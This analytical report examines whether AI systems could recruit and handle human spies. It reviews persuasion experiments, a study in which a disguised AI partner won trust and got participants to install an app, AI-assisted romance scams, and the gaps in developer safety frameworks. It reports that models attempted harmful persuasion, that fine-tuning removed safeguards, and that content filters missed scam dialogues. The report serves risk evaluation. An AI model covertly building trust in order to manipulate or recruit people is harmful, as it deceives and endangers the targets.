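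The Chinese method avoids part of the problem by recruiting people for a job that looks legal. A retired official who would refuse to spy for China might write a paper for a consultancy, then add a detail from a former colleague, and never face a clear decision to betray anyone. If this works, it can reach people with valuable knowledge entirely by message. But there is no public evidence of how often these people go on to hand over secrets.

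### Does recruitment need a human bond?

SCSP expects AI to help with every step. Its "digital case officer" would rank possible targets by access, motive and vulnerability, build psychological profiles, talk to people through invented personas, and advise agents on their security. But SCSP claims that no algorithm can build the necessary trust. It quotes Richard Moore, then head of the British intelligence service MI6, who said in 2023 that the bond that lets one person confide in another remains "uniquely stubbornly human". SCSP adds that agents who discovered they had risked their lives for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

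SCSP relies on workshops and published sources. A language model wrote its fictional scenario, in which a human officer still meets the target in person. Moore's opinion deserves some weight because he ran a service that depends on relationships with agents. But his experience is with human officers, so it can't show how well an AI system would do in their place.

Mulligan thinks AI models already rival people at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings". He cites experiments and a meta-analysis comparing human and AI persuasion, none of which involved recruiting an agent. He also told Defense One, in *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work*, that human intelligence work will need a human element for the foreseeable future.

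Mulligan's article gives a reason for meeting in person that has little to do with forming a bond. A message contains both evidence for a claim and pure persuasion, and the reader cannot separate the two. As AI makes the persuasive part stronger, a sensible reader should trust every electronic message less. Better AI persuasion could therefore make remote recruitment harder for human recruiters as well as AI ones. However, this argument is about how people should react, and many of the recruits in Europe and Israel trusted strangers on very little evidence. Someone with a security clearance and regular warnings about fake recruiters may be more careful.

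Kremidas-Courtney makes the boldest claim, that ordinary chatbots already have the skills of a trained case officer. He relies on persuasion experiments. In one, with nearly 77,000 people, training a chatbot to persuade made it up to 51 percent more effective. In another, AI models were about three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to make real donations to charity. The second result is more relevant because people gave something up, but donors don't have to keep a secret or risk prison, and they can feel proud of donating. He also mentions a person who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. This single case suggests that some people will keep up a long relationship with software.

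The online cases are strong evidence that recruitment doesn't always require a bond with the handler. Bardadim committed arson on instructions from someone he knew only as Q, though he did have a relationship with Chaliy and said he was afraid of making him angry. The Israeli student heard about the work from an acquaintance, and he and the soldier then brought in people they knew. DW reports that Russia recruits through friends and family as well as over Telegram. So an AI system might not need to win every recruit's trust itself if its first recruit can bring in others. An evaluator should count those later recruits separately, because their friend did much of the persuading.

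It is still unclear whether an AI system could recruit another Tolkachev, partly because Moore's claim is ambiguous. It could mean that a person has to feel attached to a handler before taking a great risk, or that only a real human can produce that attachment. The first could be true even if the second is false, because people can become attached to a persona they believe is real.

An experiment could separate the effect of communicating only by text from the effect of the recruiter being software. The evaluator would randomly assign stand-in targets to a human recruiter who can meet them, a human recruiter who can only send text, or an AI system that can only send text. If the three recruited 20, 8 and 7 percent of their targets, most of the AI system's disadvantage would come from the lack of meetings. If the results were 20, 18 and 7 percent, meetings would matter little and the human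 recruiter would have some skill that the AI system lacked. To test SCSP's prediction about betrayal directly, the evaluator could then tell a random half of the AI system's recruits that their handler is software, and compare how many in each half keep working.

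## What short tests of AI persuasion measure

Kremidas-Courtney claims that chatbots have a case officer's skills. He bases this on experiments in which people exchanged typed messages with an AI model for about ten minutes. The experiments are large and mostly well designed, and the models did very well in them. Their relevance to recruitment depends on what the participants had to do, which was usually to give an opinion and sometimes to sign a petition or give away a little money.

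### Changing opinions

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Its experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence.

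The 51 percent gain that Kremidas-Courtney quotes came from training models to persuade. In the most successful method, the system produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much more expensive model. The relative gain is large, but the absolute gain is only about three points of agreement on a policy question.

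Personal information helped much less. Some models received the participant's opening opinion and reasons, and some also learned from facts such as age and party. The average benefit was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. This result may not apply to a recruiter who spends months getting to know a target, because the subject was national policy and none of the information resembled Tom's three seasons out of the first team. Akbulut and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. It is therefore unclear how much knowing the listener helps, even in ordinary persuasion.

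A second project from the institute added human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI model or a neutral chat, without telling them whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

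| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours practising against the AI and looking at what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Despite these advantages, they lost to the AI, and no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

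The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from the quantity of what it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

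An AI system that poses as a consultant or a fellow chess player would look suspicious if it sent 300 words in a second. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human. The slower AI's tie with the debaters is therefore a better guide to how a disguised recruiter would perform than the faster AI's lead. Matching coached champion debaters is still impressive, and some of Russia's remote handlers seem to get results with much less skill. But the debates were about public policy, where facts are useful. If Nora sent Tom 37 facts about how badly his captain had treated him, he might become suspicious of her.

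The effect of one conversation also mostly fades. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A recruiter would have many more conversations, but this study can't show whether the effects of those conversations add up.

### Getting people to act

A handler needs an agent to do things, such as open a folder, and a better argument may not help much with that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, that measured both opinions and actions. AI models asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage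 points higher than among people who had a neutral chat. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

Among the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, those that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither experiment had enough points to rule out a moderate relationship. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

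The results for individual strategies are better evidence that changing people's opinions differs from getting them to act. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. "Commitment escalation", which resembles Burkett's series of small requests, raised signatures by 20.6 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised them by 23.7. This slightly favours Burkett, but every strategy raised signatures, and the differences between them were small.

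The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but produced action mainly among existing supporters. Existing supporters are more relevant to recruitment, because a hostile service can look for sympathisers first. If Schindler is right that Russian recruiters find people in sympathetic Telegram channels, an AI system would only have to get people who already side with Russia to act.

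The donation trial that Kremidas-Courtney cites was the last experiment in the project with the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants chose how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

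This comparison is the source of "three times as effective", but the ratio is quite uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers had to type their appeals, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. These rules were fair for a test of live text conversation, but they may have hidden skills that the canvassers use elsewhere. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect from either kind of conversation.

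Google DeepMind's studies covered a wider range of actions but did not include human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in Britain, the United States and India, and compared it with cards that gave one-sided arguments. In the public policy studies, participants could sign a petition or give up part of a $3 bonus. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between two funds, then could ask to see an adviser or stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, then could ask for advice or trade some of their bonus for a trial.

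The groups differed significantly on only two of the six kinds of action in the studies, signing the petition and staking the bonus. Overall, the model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Some of the differences between topics may come from the cards. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

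If an AI's success at persuading people about investments doesn't predict its success with supplements, neither is likely to predict its success at recruiting spies. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) acknowledges that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. It also calls the study materials a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", which is hard to reconcile with that warning. The company plans to test audio, video, and systems that can take actions as well as talk.

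### Whether a model will try

Those results concern *efficacy*. To measure *propensity*, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of its replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on participants. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, which might mean that they backfire, or that the model used them more on people who were already resisting.

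The list of techniques poorly matches what case officers do. It includes guilt, fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The last two overlap with social proof and scarcity in RASCLS. Nothing on the list corresponds to doing favours, becoming a friend or building up from small requests, so an AI system that recruited Tom the way Burkett recommends could score close to zero.

The definition behind the list has a similar gap. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, so an open offer of a good salary for stolen documents might not qualify. They also count an outcome as harmful only if it goes against the target's own interests, but in espionage the worst harm often falls on others, such as the CIA sources whom Ames named.

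Some earlier tests had no human participants. In OpenAI's MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to say a keyword or donate money. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, criticise such tests in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) for being narrow and for assuming that a model responds as a person would. In their own Attempt-to-Persuade Evaluation, a model is told to persuade a simulated listener of a claim, and another model judges whether its reply attempts to do so. The evaluation does not measure whether the attempt succeeds. Its 600 topics range from harmless opinions about cake to serious crimes and joining a terrorist group.

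Many models that refuse to help with a crime would try to persuade someone else to commit one. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30 percent of the most harmful cases. GPT-4o refused some of these requests, but almost none after the researchers fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards.

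The results soon changed. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90 percent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 percent on its high one, compared with 35 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Gemini Pro models rose and fell over a year with no clear trend, so a result for one release doesn't reliably predict the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a later generation.

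A low score on extreme topics is reassuring, but recruiters can often avoid asking for anything extreme. The fake consultancies that the FBI shut down began by paying for research reports. If a recruiter asked a model to invite a retired official to write one, the request would look like ordinary business correspondence. The evaluation also tests whether a model obeys an explicit order, so it can't show whether a system would start recruiting people unasked. Kowal and colleagues make a similar point and give the example of an AI system that slowly builds a user's trust to avoid detection.

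### Comparing the tests with recruitment

The table compares the tests with recruitment on six features. The last column shows whether the target could harm the recruiter by reporting the approach.

| Activity | Cost to the person | Duration | Repeated action | Secrecy | Chosen individual | Risk of being reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Possibly a job, freedom or life | Months or years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
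| Political opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | None | 9 minutes on average | No | No | No, though some models had personal details | No |
| Petitions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | A name and email address, or a small donation | 7 minutes on average | No | No | No | No |
| Donation trial (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Up to £1 | 10 minutes at the median | No | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's studies (Akbulut and colleagues) | Up to a small bonus | At least five exchanges | No | Only the model's goal | No | No |
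| Attempt-to-Persuade Evaluation (Kowal and colleagues) | None, as the listener is a model | One conversation | No | No | No | No |
| MakeMeSay and MakeMePay | None, as the listener is a model | One conversation | No | Not asked of the listener | No | No |

Donating £1 is a much smaller commitment than working as a recruited agent. The £1 was extra money from the study, and it went to a well-known charity. The trial doesn't show how quickly the AI's advantage would shrink as the request became more demanding, or whether any advantage would remain if the request were illegal. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour low-stakes and say that results may differ for larger donations and more serious decisions.

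A request for secrecy can change how a target responds. Tom might happily discuss his captain with Nora for an hour, then become suspicious as soon as she asked him to tell nobody. None of the experiments asked participants to keep the conversation secret. There was also no penalty for pushing too hard beyond the participant ending the conversation, whereas the target of a real recruitment pitch can call the police.

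Participants had also volunteered and were paid for their time, so they were already willing to talk. A recruiter first has to get an answer from someone who may ignore strangers. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people's attention may limit AI influence more than the choice of persuasion strategy does. For Iran's mass text messages, an evaluator would first want to know how many people replied.

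Skill in argument probably carries over to parts of recruitment, such as explaining why a target should accept a meeting or answering objections to a consulting job. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and found a significant AI advantage in 45 of them. But the participants were all talking to strangers, and the researchers warn that AI may not have the same advantage over a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts. In Herbig's study, friends and relatives recruited 30 of the Americans.

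The evidence that models persuade by adapting to a person is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that gain may come from answering the participant's objections, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It would help to compare a normal conversation with an equally long one in which the model ignores what the person says.

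Kremidas-Courtney's argument is strongest on scale. A case officer manages one relationship at a time, while commercial chatbots have hundreds of millions of conversations. But estimating how many human agents those conversations could produce requires knowing what share of people would agree to a secret act that could harm them, which these experiments don't measure.

### Thresholds and rules

Developers use tests like these to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as one of several "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without such safeguards. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen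 during interactions with the model and be likely to add harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory.

That wording could cover recruitment, since the interactions could last for months and a well-placed spy can do severe harm. But the framework doesn't mention recruitment, and the company's published test is another short one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read cards with arguments, and could then sign a petition or donate. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test found no significant difference in how effective they were, and the results were not close to the company's alert threshold.

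Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to justify much reassurance. They note that the average odds of a change in belief roughly doubled from the old model to the new one, with very wide error bars. Suppose, for example, that 100 people with opposing views talk to each model, and 10 change sides with the old one and 18 with the new one. The odds have almost doubled, but if the models were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive. The averages are consistent with that, but the error bars are too wide for the test to be strong evidence of it either.

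Even a precise average effect could understate the risk of recruitment. Few of the 421 people who talked to a chatbot in the Gemini 3 Pro test are likely to have been vulnerable to recruitment, and a hostile service may need only one agent as well placed as Ames.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Investigators might well catch a recruitment operation, but only after it had started using the model. Other developers test for manipulation before release. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

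Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ordinary experiment can't test for such harm directly, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories should assess. Its definition covers attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and mentions conversations with several turns. A government minister would clearly count as a high-stakes decision-maker, but a radar engineer like Tolkachev, who had the documents the CIA wanted, might not. Neither the European definitions nor Google DeepMind's mention recruiting a person and directing them over time, so a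 developer could follow them without testing for it.

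## Tests of trust and compliance over days and weeks

The closest thing to a published test of recruitment over time comes from research on fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, chats with them for weeks or months, then persuades them to invest in a fake platform. Like a remote recruiter, the scammer has to gain a person's trust by text and then get them to act on it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) investigated how criminal groups organise this work and tested whether an AI system could do part of it.

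### How scam compounds divide the work

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of which run from guarded compounds. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The insiders described three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call hook, line and sinker. In the first, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts. In the second, they chat with the remaining people every day under an invented identity. Once a victim trusts them, they pass the account to a senior colleague, who gets money from the victim. Of the 145 insiders, 127 reported such handovers.

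The hook roughly matches spotting and assessing, and the line roughly matches developing. The handover has no good equivalent in traditional espionage, because the victim is supposed to think that the same person is still writing. Marc Polymeropoulos's agent, who felt he was spying for one particular officer, would have noticed if a different officer had come to the next meeting.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages. The other 13 percent handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87 percent to scam labour in general. One division is limited evidence for that, although the other interviews also describe large numbers of people typing messages from scripts.

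In the 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies. None described an AI system running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were cheaper than the models. An intelligence service would weigh this differently, because a trained case officer costs far more than either.

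The compounds also fit poorly with Burkett's view of coerced agents, since their managers get a lot of work out of people who cannot leave. But team leaders watch these workers type from scripts and hold them to quotas, which no case officer can do with an agent inside a ministry.

### Seven days with two partners

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers through a university and its networks. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would text two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One of the two was actually an AI system. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone afterwards. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

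The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training over two days. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' own manuals, with the romance removed. They could send only text, so participants could not ask for a call or a photograph.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI partner's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation so that the partner could refer back to it. The surrounding software set the partner's daily agenda, spaced out its replies as a person might, and messaged again after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it.

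At the end, participants rated both partners on established scales of trust and connection, and all the effect sizes in the table favour the AI partner. Each effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. The paper labels these figures *r*, but they match its p-values only if they are standardised differences.

| Scale | What it asks about | Effect size | p-value |
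|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the participant could confide in the partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Whether the participant felt safe sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Connection | Whether the chats made the participant feel closer and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Overall average | All of the above | 0.64 | 0.007 |

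With five comparisons, a cautious threshold for significance is p < 0.01, which emotional trust and the overall average both meet. The evidence on reliableness is weaker, and neither partner had many promises to keep during a week of friendly chat. Reliableness is arguably what an agent most needs from his handler, since he may go to prison if the handler breaks a promise.

On the seventh day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. According to the paper, 46 percent did so for the AI partner and 18 percent for the human.

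Participants typically sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI partner. One called the conversation "almost addictive". Some briefly wondered whether the partner was software, but nearly all of them decided it was human. The AI once forgot a participant's name, but the participant accepted its apology.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed differences all along but had no reason to act on them, since nothing was at stake.

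### How strong the compliance result is

The paper gives percentages for the app request but no counts. With 22 participants, the closest whole numbers are 10 for the AI partner and 4 for the human. The 95 percent confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) run from 27 to 65 percent for the AI partner and from 7 to 39 percent for the human. These intervals are too wide for either percentage to be much use in estimating how many people would comply in another group.

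The difference should be tested with McNemar's test rather than by comparing the two intervals, because the same 22 people answered both requests. Someone who installs anything a friend suggests, or who never installs apps, would give both partners the same answer, which is no evidence of which partner was more persuasive. McNemar's test therefore uses only the people who said yes to one partner and no to the other. It calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly.

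The published percentages don't show how many people said yes to both. The table covers every possible number, assuming the counts were 10 and 4.

| Installed both apps | Only the AI partner's | Only the human's | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI partner, which is possible but can't be established from the percentages alone. The result is suggestive, and a fairly small study could test it more conclusively. If the true gap is as large as observed, about 65 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it even in the least favourable row.

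The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner recommended a productivity app, each with a different story, and more participants wouldn't fix this flaw in the design. The AI persona had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it may have felt like doing someone a favour. Some people also prefer productivity apps to puzzle apps. Randomly swapping the apps and stories between the partners would have removed this problem.

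The study also had no comparison group that received the same request without a week of conversation first. If 40 percent of participants would have installed an app for a partner they had met that morning, the week of trust-building achieved very little. The setting itself made participants more likely to agree. A university had introduced the partners, the apps were ordinary and came from official stores, and the AI persona mentioned the approaching end of the study on the day it asked. Participants could easily have taken the request for one more task. The study's confidentiality rule may also have made them more likely to agree, if it discouraged them from showing the messages to a sceptical friend.

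The ten withdrawals affect the comparison between the two partners less than they might, because each participant was paired with both, so both lost the same people. Gressel and colleagues say the ten left for lack of time or interest. But a measure of recruitment should include people who lose interest. If all ten would have refused both requests, the compliance rates fall to 31 percent and 12.5 percent.

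The comparison with human skill is the hardest part to interpret. The human partners had six hours of training, which is too little to make someone a case officer, and the researchers acknowledge that these partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The AI partner may also have won partly because it was available more, much as the AI in the debating experiments won partly by writing more. If so, this is a real advantage that an AI recruiter would also have, but it is little evidence of good judgement.

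On the other hand, the 46 percent may be too low for newer models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and GPT-4o from the year before. Newer models are much better at long tasks and would probably make fewer slips like the forgotten name. I would therefore not treat the figure as an upper limit or a forecast.

### Weeks of conversation with a known AI

Longer experiments have many more participants, but the people in them know they are talking to software. The largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged users to form a relationship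 with it.

The warmer versions made participants more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and they relied on the model slightly more, by 2.7 points. Sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. But the warm versions became less engaging over time, and their lead over the cold ones shrank from 11 points to 4. About 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Charney describes something similar in spies who grow dependent on a handler after the excitement fades, though those spies also feared the police.

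At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once. Choosing to give up time is better evidence of attachment than a questionnaire answer, though participants gave up very little.

Evaluators should be cautious about assuming that more warmth or memory helps. Moderate warmth worked best, and the warmest version put people off. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered earlier chats, but this made little difference to most outcomes. Memory may still matter more in handling agents, since nobody in this experiment depended on the model to remember anything important.

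Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found a similar pattern over five days of conversations about personal relationships. Their 992 participants felt closer to the model each day and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it knew anything about them. On the first day, models instructed to personalise their answers had less influence. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a stranger who already seems to know them. A recruiter who starts with a detailed file on a target could provoke the same reaction.

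Flattery has a small but lasting effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable model, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. After three weeks, people with the agreeable model were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were a little less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people.

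These results suggest that a model can partly fill the role of confidant that Burkett wants a case officer to play. But participants had asked for advice about their own problems. Following a chatbot's advice about a difficult sister is very different from copying documents at its request, and none of these studies had the model ask for anything on its own behalf.

People may become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reported higher emotional dependence after four weeks, but had no comparison group without a chatbot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week trial in which people assigned to social and emotional conversations became more attached, but self-reported dependency did not measurably rise.

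*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may explain the difference. If so, human case officers who can meet their targets may have an advantage over AI.

In the most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. This could matter for recruitment, because a person who sees fewer friends has fewer chances to be talked out of a bad idea. However, most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the trial did not test whether ChatGPT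 influenced them.

Exercise coaching is the closest harmless parallel to handling people through repeated tasks. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed people who used a coaching chatbot for six weeks. An empathetic version tended to do better on step counts but had no strong general effect on how people rated the chatbot. Eighteen participants did not complete the six weeks. Since some people did not finish even a program meant to improve their health, evaluators should expect many dropouts in any long test of handling and decide beforehand how to count them.

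### AI in real scams

Real scams have the high stakes that the experiments lack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a network, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men with a fake dating service. Social media adverts led them to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist. On Telegram, they received both automated replies and messages from human workers using ChatGPT. A second persona, the "mentor", then took over and set a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment.

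This closely resembles developing, transfer and tasking, and it apparently worked on people who didn't know about the AI. How often it worked is unclear. OpenAI says the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its evidence came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims. OpenAI also thinks the targeted adverts were a key reason people engaged. Because humans, adverts and software were all involved, nobody can say how much the AI contributed.

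OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Workers used ChatGPT to create personas and to write and translate messages, some of which told targets to keep the conversation secret. Secrecy is a feature of recruitment that the short persuasion experiments left out, but the report does not establish how many targets obeyed. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and could not confirm the losses they mentioned.

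The same accounts contained records of workers' debts and fines and references to detention and escape attempts, so the network evidently still needed people. The case is therefore evidence that AI can assist human scammers, but weak evidence about what an AI system could do alone.

Friendly conversation is also hard to recognise as part of a crime. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues, which covered only the first two stages of the scam. The filters flagged few of the dialogues, and every flag the researchers checked was a false alarm over a harmless remark. OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet network began with a lead from WhatsApp. A test of exposure should therefore include reports from other people and companies as well as automatic checks on single messages.

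*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI system posed as a potential victim and waited for real scammers to write. In one conversation, a scammer made contact on Truth Social, moved to WhatsApp after five days, and by day 12 was pressing the supposed victim to install a trading app. The researchers stopped after 28 days, when the scammer was still sending worried messages.

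An AI system, with some human oversight, can keep up a false identity for four weeks with a scammer who has not agreed to take part in a study. But the scammer hoped to make money and so had a strong reason to overlook oddities, whereas a recruiter's target has reason to be suspicious of them, at least once the requests become risky.

OpenAI's February report also describes a case much closer to espionage, in which accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy to American state officials and policy analysts. The emails resembled the fake consulting firms' approaches, but an email draft is evidence only of an attempt at first contact, not of any later step in the cycle.

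### The steps tested with real people

Controlled experiments have covered the middle of the recruitment cycle much better than either end.

| Step | Controlled tests with real people | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | None of these studies | Whether an AI system can find someone with the right access |
| Assessing | Conversations that drew out personal information | Whether the system judges correctly who would agree, refuse or report it |
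| Developing | Seven days with a disguised AI partner, and up to five weeks with an open one | Getting a first reply, and keeping a disguise for months |
| Recruiting | A request to install a harmless app | Agreement to a secret act that carries a personal risk |
| Handling | Exercise coaching over six weeks | Risky tasks, false reports, fear and broken promises |
| Transferring or ending | A choice to say goodbye | Moving a person to a new handler, or stopping without a complaint |

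The gaps are larger than they appear in the table because no single study combines all the strengths of the others. The seven-day experiment disguised the AI partner, but participants were asked for almost nothing. The month-long trials lasted long enough for attachment to grow, but everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The scams involved deception, secrecy and serious losses, but there was no control group and no reliable count of the people who refused.

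## AI systems that enlist or pressure people unprompted

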